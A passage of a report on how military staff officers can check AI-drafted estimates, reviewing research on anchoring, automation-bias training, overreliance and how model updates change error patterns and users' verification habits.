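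She then looks at the model's answer, which she should obtain without telling the model her own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), had some clinicians paste their diagnoses into a GPT-4 system before it gave its own analysis. In a sample of 29 of these cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. This happened even though the model had instructions to disregard what the clinician had written. The clinician's influence can be good or bad, as the title of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) indicates, but either way the model's answer is no longer a separate opinion.

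The third step is to explain the gap. The draft's 480,000 litres is outside the officer's range and 80,000 above her central figure. The difference is about what eight units hold, so she might suspect double counting and add up the column herself. Her own estimate could also be too low if one of the thirty-five reports she didn't open comes from a depot with far more fuel than an ordinary unit. She has to look in the reports to find out which explanation is right.

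If the gap comes from her own sample, she adopts the draft's figure, and if it comes from the draft, she corrects the draft. If she can't explain the gap, she can give the commander both figures and say so.

She can use the independent estimate to find large errors, but a draft total inside her range may still be wrong, as 410,000 litres would be. If the forty reports vary as much as the first five, she would have to read 31 of them to narrow the range to 10,000 litres either way. Adding up the column would be much quicker.

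The figure an officer writes down before opening the AI's draft also helps her instructor see whether the draft influenced her. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a person whose answer matches the AI's may have relied on it or may already have agreed with it. If the officer's written estimate was five days and she briefs six after reading the draft, her instructor can see that the draft changed her mind and ask why.

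The two routines find different errors in the fuel example.

| Error | Does source checking find it? | Does the independent estimate find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The cited report doesn't mention a convoy | Yes | No |
| The total counts eight units twice | Only if she redoes the sum | Yes |
| The total counts one unit twice | Only if she redoes the sum | No |
| The draft omits the water in the tank | Only in the last step | One chance in eight |
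| A battalion overstated its fuel | No | Not if she uses the same reports |
| A forty-first unit sent no report | Only with a list of units | No |

### Who should answer first

Making an estimate before seeing the model's is meant to reduce *anchoring*, people's tendency to keep their own estimates close to a figure they have already seen. An officer who reads the model's estimate of "six days" and then skims five reports may adjust her view a little, but she starts from six days rather than from what the reports contain.

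In an early experiment, this kind of precaution helped, but only partly. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think, which required them to answer first, ask for the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

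When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw it immediately found the right ingredient 8% of the time. People using the three designs found it 27% of the time, and people with no AI found it 49% of the time. The designs therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. They also reduced agreement with the wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%.

The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting half a minute. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, participants did about equally well with the designs (57%) and without them (56%).

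Later work suggests that some ways of prompting people to think can make them less accurate. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several designs for AI-assisted writing. Adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, accuracy was higher with a what-if design than with no intervention, but lowest with a design based on assumptions.

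Professionals who answer first may also stick too firmly to their own answers. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's flags together with the image, and eight recorded their own diagnosis first. Those who saw the flags from the start marked a flagged finding as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first.

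The radiologists who answered first revised only 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed. The AI alone was right 94% of the time and they were right 90%, so they probably rejected a good deal of correct advice. They may have anchored less on the AI, but they seem to have anchored on their own answers instead.

On the findings where radiologists were least likely to disagree about the correct diagnosis, participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96%. Taken at face value, answering first adds four points when the advice is wrong and loses two when it is right. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, answering first helps overall only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. If the AI is wrong one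 time in ten, accepting wrong advice would have to be at least 4.5 times as harmful as rejecting right advice for answering first to be worthwhile. These thresholds are only illustrative because the differences are small for a study of 19 people, but accepting a wrong estimate of when fuel runs out could easily be that much more harmful than rejecting a right one.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reaches a compatible conclusion after reanalysing an experiment in which people judged defendants' risk of re-arrest. Letting people decide first can improve their reliance on the AI, but it doesn't necessarily help them tell which cases the AI would judge better than they would.

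The trial by Everett and colleagues is closer to staff work because it used a language model and open-ended written answers. Seventy clinicians worked through up to six patient cases. One group started with the GPT-4 system's opinion. The other group first answered using conventional resources such as medical reference sites, then saw the system's opinion and could revise their answers.

Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the model's opinion first, 82% when they saw it second, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The three-point difference between the two orders could well be chance (p = 0.22), and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, clinicians who saw the model's opinion first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher.

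This counts against answering first if the only goal is a higher average score. But the model alone scored 87%, so almost any arrangement that moved clinicians toward its answers would have raised their scores. The trial provides less evidence about what happens when a model is badly wrong. Copying the clinician's answers into the system may also have disadvantaged the second-opinion group by making the model's advice less independent. Even so, after that group saw the model's opinion, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

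These clinicians were also more willing to change their minds than the radiologists were. Fourteen of the 43 in the second-opinion group had no further conversation with the model after submitting a case, and all of them still changed something. One possible reason is that the system listed where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed and briefly critiqued each diagnosis, which is close to the step of explaining the gap. Everett and colleagues didn't test this feature separately, and the model left it out in 10% of second-opinion cases, but a similar comparison could help a staff benefit from a prior estimate without clinging to it.

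### Enough knowledge and an outside source

Neither routine works for someone who doesn't know enough to judge the evidence. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and members of the public made tutoring decisions with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, the public chose wrongly 75.5% of the time. Experience helped, but the tutors still chose wrongly 66% of the time. When the AI added written reasoning but no highlighting, the two groups didn't differ significantly.

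More time can't make up for missing knowledge either. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) measured whether time helps people move away from a wrong AI prediction, using cases in which participants already knew enough to correct it. An officer who has no idea how much fuel a unit holds can't correct a wrong total by looking at it longer. If she is honest, her range will be so wide that no draft could fall outside it. A range that wide is a sign that she needs to ask a fuel specialist or look up last month's figures before relying on her own estimate.

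Both routines also require a source that doesn't come from the model. An officer who asks the model to quote the report, or to produce the rough estimate, is checking the model against itself. A second model is a weaker check than it appears, because models share some of their errors. Even the unit reports may not be independent. If a battalion used GenAI.mil to write its report and the model got a figure wrong, an officer who opens that report will see the same wrong figure. The officer would need the fuel gauge reading or the depot's records to catch the mistake.

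Sometimes she won't have access to the source reports, because a higher headquarters may receive only the finished estimate while the forty reports stay on another network. She can still compare the total with last month's, but she can't tell whether the engineers' report mentions a convoy. If the commander's plan depends on that convoy, she should ask the unit about it or brief it as unconfirmed.

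## Whether training makes people check

An officer who can list the steps of source checking may still brief a total without opening any of the reports behind it. The measure of a course in verification habits is therefore whether she checks an ordinary draft when nobody reminds her. Psychologists tried to instil such habits in simulated cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed, and their experiments still supply much of the evidence.

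### Doubting an aid and following it anyway

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on one such research programme, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong or miss things, and that the gauges and map were always right.

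Of 100 events, the aid failed to flag six and gave a wrong directive on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unflagged events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the map or gauges on the same screen contradicted every one.

On average, these students estimated that about 18% of the aid's directives were wrong, when the true figure was 6%. Teaching them only that the aid makes mistakes would have told them something they already believed. The belief may still have helped a little, since students who gave higher estimates tended to follow fewer wrong directives (a correlation of −0.44). But catching more wrong directives would also have given a student reason to raise her estimate.

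Another of Skitka's studies suggests where checking fails. Seventy students imagined they were pilots whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. In each of 18 trials, they read how reliable each source was, which varied, and chose which engine to shut down. They followed the computer about as often as the gauges (an average of 0.01, with +1 for the computer and −1 for the gauges). When one source was more reliable, most students followed it, whether it was the computer or the gauges.

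Skitka concluded that people who follow a wrong directive have mostly failed to look at the other source, rather than looked at it and discounted it. The evidence is indirect, because a written question is much easier than a live task. The conclusion also applies better to reading a gauge than to reading a document. The physicians who used CORA looked at the cited passages, but many still misjudged what the passages proved. A course for staff officers therefore has to get them to open the reports and teach them to read the reports critically, and the cockpit experiments are relevant only to the first.

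### Three briefings for the same task

Before the engine study, Skitka tested whether training could get people to check. The experiment used the same simulator and 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in two-person crews. Each student heard one of three spoken briefings, practised for five minutes and then flew four flights, which again included six silent events and six wrong directives.

| Briefing | What the students heard | Average number of wrong directives followed, out of six |
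|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | They could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map | 3.84 (64%) |
| Verification | They must check every directive | 3.31 (55%) |
| Automation bias | They must check every directive, because people rely too much on such aids and make two kinds of error, which they can avoid | 2.59 (43%) |

The automation-bias briefing reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary briefing. That is a good result for a few minutes of talk, but the students who heard it still followed more than 40% of the wrong directives.

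Skitka reports that this briefing also did significantly better than the plain instruction to verify, but that is less certain. She gives an F statistic of 12.80 for the effect of the briefings, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. Her averages and standard deviations imply an F of only about 3.8 if 32 crews heard each briefing. At that value, the automation-bias briefing still beats the ordinary one, but its lead over the instruction to verify could be due to chance. It is therefore unclear whether explaining the errors adds much to a firm order to check.

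None of the briefings changed the number of omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A wrong directive appears on the screen and can prompt a trained student to check, but when the aid misses an event, she can catch it only by regularly scanning the gauges while steering. The automation-bias briefing told students to watch the system even when the aid was silent, but that evidently wasn't enough.

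The officer is in the same position when the fuel draft leaves out the water in the storage tank. Tying the search for omissions to something that always happens might help. For example, a staff could require her to read the remarks in five reports the draft doesn't cite before each estimate goes to the commander. The experiment didn't test such a rule.

Two cheaper measures also made no difference. With one, half of the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every directive, and they made as many errors as the others. This suggests that GenAI.mil's standing reminder to double-check everything may not reduce errors either.

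The second crew member didn't help, although both people were responsible for watching the instruments. If two people working separately would each miss 31% of the silent events (1.85 out of six), both should miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The pairs missed far more than that. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and people often put in less effort when they share a task. A second officer who glances over the fuel estimate while writing her own annex may add just as little.

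### Two accounts of which errors fell

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that training focused on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. In 1998, members of the same programme had instead reported that training reduced omission errors among students, and that bias persisted despite explicit training to verify.

Both claims about omission errors concern students, and may well concern the same students. If so, two reports of a single experiment disagree about its result, and a wording error or a change in the analysis is a more likely cause than any difference in how people behaved. If the students were not the same, a difference in participants or equipment could explain the conflict. The programme also ran a companion experiment with pilots, all in two-person crews, at a NASA research centre, but neither claim is about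 those pilots.

Skitka's report to NASA is consistent with the 2000 paper and gives the average for each group, so the finding that commission errors fell is better supported. The other finding from 1998 is compatible with that fall. Students who were told in their briefing that they must verify still followed more than half of the wrong directives, which is certainly persistent bias.

### Feeling responsible

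Instructions might work better if people had to answer for the result. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this with pilots on simulated flights in airline-type "glass cockpits", in which computer displays replace most of the dials. The flights included chances to make omission and commission errors. Making some pilots more accountable for their performance than others didn't significantly change how well they flew.

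However, some pilots said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation, whatever the researchers had told them. These pilots double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern after the fact, so it doesn't show that a course could produce the same feeling, or that the feeling caused the checking. Careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable.

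The pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that they would have expected but that hadn't been there. An officer who sincerely says she opened the engineers' report may likewise be remembering what she normally does. People evaluating a course would get better evidence from a log of the files she opened, or from asking her a question she could answer only if she had read the report.

### Practising with an aid that fails

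Trainees can experience failures as well as hear about them in a briefing. In a laboratory experiment published in 2008, 24 people ran a simulated process-control system, supervising machinery from a screen. When a fault occurred, an automated aid diagnosed it and recommended what to do. The researchers measured checking directly, by recording how much information each person looked up to verify the diagnosis, instead of inferring it from errors.

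People who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked significantly more than the others, though their checking was still incomplete. Those who followed a false diagnosis had usually checked too little, but checking too little didn't always lead to an error. With only 24 people and few false diagnoses, the study is better evidence that the training improved checking than that it prevented wrong decisions.

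This training falls between the two kinds that staffs have to choose from. The failures were specific to one aid, just as an error cue is specific to one model. But the trainees learned to look up the evidence before accepting a diagnosis, not to predict when that aid would fail. Looking up the evidence is useful with any aid.

Whether an officer learns one model's error patterns or a general habit of checking probably depends on which failures her instructor chooses. If every faulty practice draft contains a miscounted table, she may learn only to recheck tables. If one draft counts eight units twice, another cites a report that doesn't mention the convoy, and a third leaves out the water in the tank, she can't catch them all by looking for one cue and will have to go back to the reports each time.

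The instructor also has to decide how many drafts should be faulty. If the model gets one draft in twenty wrong and the officer practises on ten ordinary drafts, she has only a 40% chance of seeing a faulty one, so the instructor will have to plant some errors. Planting errors in half the drafts would make practice efficient, but she might then expect the same error rate at work and reject sound drafts. Telling her the model's real error rate at the end of the course should help, although the students in Skitka's experiment overestimated their aid's errors even after 100 events.

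### Whether training can prevent automation bias

In a 2010 review of research on automation, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments described so far support this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". The students who heard the best briefing still followed 43% of the wrong directives, and the process-control trainees still checked too little.

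Training still has some effect. Commission errors fell by a third after a short briefing, and exposure to failures increased checking. For a staff, a one-third cut in the wrong figures that reach the commander would be well worth having.

These experiments also don't show what longer training could achieve. The students had a spoken briefing and five minutes of practice, then flew the test flights immediately. They took part for course credit, and the flights had no real consequences. Armies teach soldiers to clear a rifle safely through repeated drill, so one short session is a poor test of what military training could do. Much of the benefit could also have faded within a month, but nobody retested the students to find out.

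The evidence against instructions alone is stronger. The word "Verify" on the screen had no measurable effect, and the drop seen with the order to check every directive could be due to chance.

### Trained physicians and faulty advice

The most relevant trial with a language model involved much longer training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course on what language models can do, how to write requests and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult conventional reference material and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

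Half of the physicians got the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

| Measure | Sound advice on all six cases | Faulty advice on three of six | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
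| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The averages understate the harm because they include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, then on the other three the gap in reasoning scores was about 23 points before adjustment, and the share of correct leading diagnoses fell from about 90% to about 62%. The effect was probably larger still among physicians who opened the recommendations, since those who never did could hardly have been misled by them.

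Twenty hours of AI literacy training therefore didn't fully protect these physicians from bad advice, even though they could consult other references and had about twelve minutes for each case. But the trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it and the groups differed only in the advice they received. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points or many more.

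Two other recent trials also could not compare trained physicians with untrained ones, because all their participants already had AI training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* enrolled 60 physicians. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) randomised 72 physicians to test a behavioural nudge, a small prompt towards more careful use.

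An experiment to test whether training makes people check AI advice would need four groups: trained and untrained people, each with sound or faulty advice. If training produces calibrated reliance, faulty advice should hurt the trained group less than the untrained group, and sound advice should help both equally. A military school could run this cheaply using staff exercises with known answers, by giving half of a class the faulty drafts before the course and the other half afterwards.

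### A literacy course with a comparison group

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 experiment that assigned AI-literacy training at random but did not measure checking. In it, 141 people played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word in a text, imitated sample answers and chose between two replies to earn a reward, with short explanations along the way. Another 133 people watched an eleven-minute video on the history of AI.

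Each participant then talked with a chatbot that tried to get them to donate to a charity, hand over money for no particular cause or book a featured hotel. The tutorial group had 42% lower odds of complying than the video group. If half of the video group had complied, that would correspond to about 37% of the tutorial group. The true reduction in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

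Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, so a general loss of trust probably doesn't explain the difference. In the hotel task, people who had taken the tutorial also spent about a third longer with the chatbot, which may mean they considered its suggestions more carefully.

However, resisting a chatbot isn't the same as catching its errors. The tutorial group was less likely to pay the chatbot that asked for money without a cause, but also less likely to donate to a real charity. Among those who gave money, tutorial participants gave more to the charity and less to the other chatbot than the video group. This could be a sign of better judgement, but the comparison leaves out everyone who gave nothing, so it no longer compares randomly assigned groups.

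## What a model update does to each kind of training

In the training experiments described so far, the AI system never changed partway through. Military staffs do have to adapt to new models. GenAI.mil, for example, added Gemini 3.1 Pro a few months after the portal opened. An experiment in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) found that switching to a more accurate model can hurt the performance of people who have learned where the old one fails.

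### A better model and a worse result

Online workers sorted box-like objects into defective and non-defective ones with help from an AI called Marvin. The right answers were random, so workers couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves, but Marvin's mistakes followed a rule they could discover, such as being wrong about every blue square. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing if they computed the right answer instead. They saw their reward after each object, so they could gradually work out when to trust Marvin.

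Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. After 75 of the 150 objects, some workers got a compatible update, which was right 85% of the time and made no new mistakes. For example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which was equally accurate but failed on objects the old version had handled correctly. Compared with no update, the compatible one improved workers' performance, while the incompatible one reduced it because workers had to learn its errors from scratch.

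The payments help explain this. A worker who knows the old rule perfectly accepts 80 correct recommendations in 100 objects and earns 320 cents. Suppose the update then moves all of Marvin's errors to objects she trusts. If she keeps following the old rule, she accepts 65 correct recommendations and 15 wrong ones:

65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents

Once she learns the new rule, she earns 85 × 4 = 340 cents per 100 objects, 20 more than before the update. Until then, she earns 300 cents less per 100 than before. With 75 objects left, she would have to learn the new rule within about five of them to come out ahead. The heavy penalty for mistakes increases the loss, but even if a wrong acceptance cost only 4 cents, she would earn 200 cents per 100 objects instead of 320 while she followed the old rule.

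A logistics officer would probably relearn more slowly than these workers, because she may wait weeks to find out that an estimate was wrong. But she knows something about fuel, so some of the new errors might look odd to her even if no course had mentioned them.

### Counting what an update breaks

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users could rely on with a compatibility score:

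Compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Compatibility is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right, so a score of 1 means that the new version made no new errors. To see what ordinary retraining does, researchers trained simple prediction models on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The models predicted whether a convict would reoffend, a borrower would default or a patient would die in hospital. The extra data improved overall performance every time, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new version gets 60% of the old version's correct cases wrong.

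The score counts every new error, but a user is harmed only by those she doesn't check for. Bansal and colleagues call an update *locally compatible* with a particular user if it adds no errors in cases where she was right to trust the old model. If a new version of Gemini makes new mistakes in long tables, they don't harm an officer who already rechecks long tables.

A *negative flip* is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Researchers calculate the rate of negative flips in two ways, which can give very different figures. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) divided the number of flips by all cases. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) did the same for updates to small language models that they had trained further for each task. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng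 and Lu (2026) divided by only the cases the old model got right, which gives one minus the compatibility score. Multiplying their rate by the old model's accuracy converts it to a share of all cases.

The table gives both rates for several updates. The Llama, Vicuna and Phi figures are from Echterhoff and colleagues, and the Qwen and Mistral figures are from Sheng and Lu. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most sensible continuation of a text, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU test.

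| Update | Test | Flips as a share of all cases | Flips as a share of cases the old model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | HellaSwag | 10.3% | 14.1% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | GSM8K | 11.6% | 43% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | GSM8K | 2.0% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro | 12.2% | 29.3% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MMLU-Pro | 7.8% | 28.3% |

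Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the mathematics problems, and after the update its successor failed more than half of those. That loss looks small as a share of all problems, which could mislead an officer deciding whether to keep relying on the model where she used to trust it. The share of previously correct answers that became wrong is more useful to her.

An update can leave average accuracy almost unchanged while many individual answers flip between right and wrong. Llama 1 scored 72.7% on HellaSwag and Llama 2 scored 72.9%, but about 10% of the answers went from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right. Some of these changes happen even without a real change in design. Yan and colleagues compared two image-recognition models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting points. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they gave different answers on 10.4%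 of the images.

Summaries are closer to what staffs ask for but harder to score. Echterhoff and colleagues found that between 33% and 55% of a set of dialogue summaries scored worse after an update. The score counts words shared with a reference summary, so many of these drops may reflect trivial changes in wording.

A flip rate from one task does not predict the rate on another. Across Sheng and Lu's five main updates and six tests, flips ranged from 2.6% to 55.2% of the cases the old model got right. In the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the rate was 2.6% on school mathematics and 41.5% on graduate-level science questions. The models were all small, and Sheng and Lu switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so the rates for the versions of Gemini and ChatGPT on GenAI.mil could be quite different.

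A tool that warned users which answers an update had made worse would help. Sheng and Lu tested several signals that such a tool could use. The new model's confidence in its answer worked best on multiple-choice questions, while comparing the two versions' word probabilities helped more often on hard mathematics and programming. All the signals require access to the model's internal workings, which commercial products generally don't give users.

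They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the three combinations of update and test they reported, accuracy fell by 0.3 points in one, stayed the same in another and rose by 1.8 points in the third. Going back to the old model repairs some flips but also loses some of the new model's improvements.

Developers can train a new model to produce fewer flips by penalising new errors or nudging it towards the old model's behaviour. Echterhoff and colleagues cut flips by 40% for the Llama update on HellaSwag, but by no more than about 5% for Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 on the multiple-choice and mathematics tests. A military customer could ask developers to do this, but a staff with access only to the finished product can't do it themselves.

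### How a cue can fail without any flips

Suppose a staff's language model has produced 200 outputs, 20 of them wrong. A cue flags 48 outputs, of which 12 are wrong, and an officer who checks an output catches an error 90% of the time. If she checks the flagged outputs, she catches an average of 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 errors. If she checks 48 random outputs instead, an average of 4.8 are wrong and she catches 4.3. After an update, the new model makes 10 errors on the same tasks, and the cue flags 40 outputs, of which two are wrong.

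| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs out of 200 | 20 | 10 |
| Outputs the cue flags | 48 | 40 |
| Wrong outputs among those | 12 | 2 |
| Errors she catches by following the cue | 10.8 | 1.8 |
| Errors she catches by checking as many outputs at random | 4.3 | 1.8 |

With the new model, checking the outputs the cue flags catches no more errors than checking the same number at random. The cue's advantage over random checking is its coverage (the share of errors it flags) divided by the share of all outputs it flags. That ratio was 60% ÷ 24% = 2.5 for the old model and is 20% ÷ 20% = 1 for the new one. The 90% catch rate doesn't affect this comparison, as long as it is the same for flagged and unflagged outputs.

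This can happen without a single negative flip. Eight of the old model's errors fell outside the cue, and so do eight of the new model's. If they are the same eight, the update corrected ten of the twelve errors that the cue used to mark and changed nothing else, so its compatibility score would be a perfect 1. A cue keeps working only if the old model's errors remain errors, and a flip rate doesn't measure that because it tracks only the answers that used to be right.

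Such an update mostly removes errors the officer was already catching. She misses 9.2 errors with the old model and 8.2 with the new one, so halving the model's errors reduces the errors that reach the commander by only 11%. An update could also increase the number that reach the commander. If the new model made 12 errors, all of them outside the cue, she would miss them all, although the model would still be more accurate than before.

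Sheng and Lu don't report how many old errors persisted, but their counts allow an estimate.

| Update and test | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, MMLU-Pro | 29% | about 76% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, GSM8K | 5% | about 24% |

The Gemma figure assumes that the researchers excluded few answers for running too long. The Gemma update caused far fewer flips than the Qwen update, but it fixed about three-quarters of the old model's errors, so a list of those errors would mostly be out of date. After the Qwen update, such a list would still be mostly accurate, but it would omit 365 new errors in 3,000 questions.

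Part of the persistence on MMLU-Pro is due to the test's difficulty. Qwen3 got 56% of all the questions wrong, so it would have missed about 56% of the questions its predecessor missed even if the two models' errors were unrelated. The counts also track individual questions, while a cue describes a type of task. A new model might miscount different tables from the old one but still miscount long tables as often, and the officer's cue would then be just as useful.

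### Errors that different models share

Cues would survive updates better if models tended to fail on the same kinds of items, and there is good evidence that their errors overlap. Two models that fail on the same item may give different wrong answers or the same one. A cue survives if the new model still fails on the kind of item the cue describes, whatever wrong answer it gives. Identical wrong answers matter when an officer compares two models, because she will see no disagreement to investigate.

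*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and used different designs.

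This is strong evidence against relying on a second model's opinion. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the two products had no publicly stated connection. Both models missed about 22% of the test's questions, and comparing their answers would have revealed almost none of those errors.

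The measure is much less informative about cues, because it leaves out how often both models fail on the same question. Suppose two models each get 20 of 200 questions wrong, but only two of those questions are the same. If their wrong answers to those two match, the models score 100% on this measure, even though 18 of the second model's 20 errors are new to someone who has studied the first.

Tieman and Markou (2026) combine both kinds of overlap in a more recent study, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions and counted how often two models were wrong in the same way when at least one of them was wrong. The score, corrected for chance, averaged about 0.14, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Current models therefore share errors more often than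 chance would produce, but far from completely.

The scores behind the average also vary widely between pairs of models. On graduate-level science questions, the uncorrected score was 0.47 for one pair and 0.02 for another. A staff that moves from Gemini to ChatGPT can't know in advance whether its old list of errors still applies.

Failing on the same kind of item may be more common than these scores imply, since they don't count questions that two models both miss with different answers. For example, all five models in Saban's tests failed on long conversations, so a warning about long conversations is much more likely to outlast an update than a warning about a single model's arithmetic. Yan and colleagues found a similar overlap when they trained the same image-recognition design twice. Flips were only about 30% as common as they would have been if the two versions' errors were independent.

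An error can also persist in a different form. Echterhoff and colleagues count a change from one wrong answer to another as an inconsistency, because users may have developed ways of coping with a model's known mistakes. Suppose an officer knows that her model counts some units twice, so she always looks for duplicate rows. If the new version leaves units out instead, the total is still wrong and the table cue still leads her to the right column, but she finds no duplicates. A cue to add up the column is more useful to her than a cue to look for a particular mistake.

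### Not knowing what changed

An officer can't adjust her cues unless she knows that the model has changed and how. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes cases where users can't understand why the same request now produces a different answer. Sometimes nobody has recorded what changed. In other cases a record exists, but users can't access it, or it is too technical for someone with a briefing in an hour. A developer can also change how the tool processes files or displays results without changing the model, and the officer's sense of when to trust the tool may no longer be accurate.

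Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users only about changes large enough to affect how they should rely on the system. Users who were notified of every change would soon stop reading the notices. The logistics staff, for example, might get a two-line notice that the new version adds up long tables correctly but has started to confuse dates.

To write such a notice, the staff would have to run its 200 test questions through the new model. The results are less certain for better models because they make fewer errors. If the new model gets ten questions wrong and the cue marks two of them, the coverage is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56%. Since the cue marks 20% of the outputs, it could be worthless or still nearly three times as good as random checking. The staff would need about 2,000 questions to collect 100 errors from a model that is wrong 5% of the time. This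 work might also produce a shorter list of error patterns, since GPT-4o had only one worth teaching, compared with five for GPT-3.5-turbo.

The choice of examples also affects whether users understand the change. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct the moves of a software agent in a simple grid game. Participants were warned that updates could make the agent worse, and the software then offered them an updated one. One group compared the old and new agents on the board they had just worked on. Another compared them on the board where the agents' scores differed most.

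When the update was worse across a range of boards, people who saw the familiar board recognised this only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. Those who saw the board with the greatest contrast recognised it 72.7% of the time. The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so an instructor can't rely on trainees to report poorly chosen examples.

Game agents differ greatly from language models, but the method is easy to copy. An instructor who has both versions' answers to the 200 questions could pick the few questions on which the answers differ most and show officers both answers side by side. That would teach them more about the update than another demonstration of the fuel estimate, unless the update changed that estimate. The staff would need to save the old version's answers before the developer withdraws that version.

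### What an update does to verification habits

General checking habits don't depend on knowing a particular model's error patterns, so an officer can keep using them even if nobody tells her about an update. But she may check less often if the new model is better.

Suppose she checks every output and catches 90% of the errors. The old model was wrong once in ten outputs, so she found an error about once in 11 checks. The new one is wrong once in 20, so she finds one about once in 22. The chance that she finds no errors in ten checks rises from 39% to 63%. Each check that finds nothing makes the next one seem less necessary. This is an inference, but it fits the process-control experiment in which people who had experienced an aid's rare failures checked it more thoroughly than those who hadn't.

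The remaining errors may also be harder to find. If the new model's mistakes are better written, or if the developer has removed the obvious ones, the same check will catch a smaller share. With the old model, she checked everything and let two of the 20 errors through. The new model makes half as many errors, so she lets more than two through if her catch rate drops below 80%. If it fell from 90% to 75%, she would pass more errors to the commander than before, even though the model had improved and she still checked everything.

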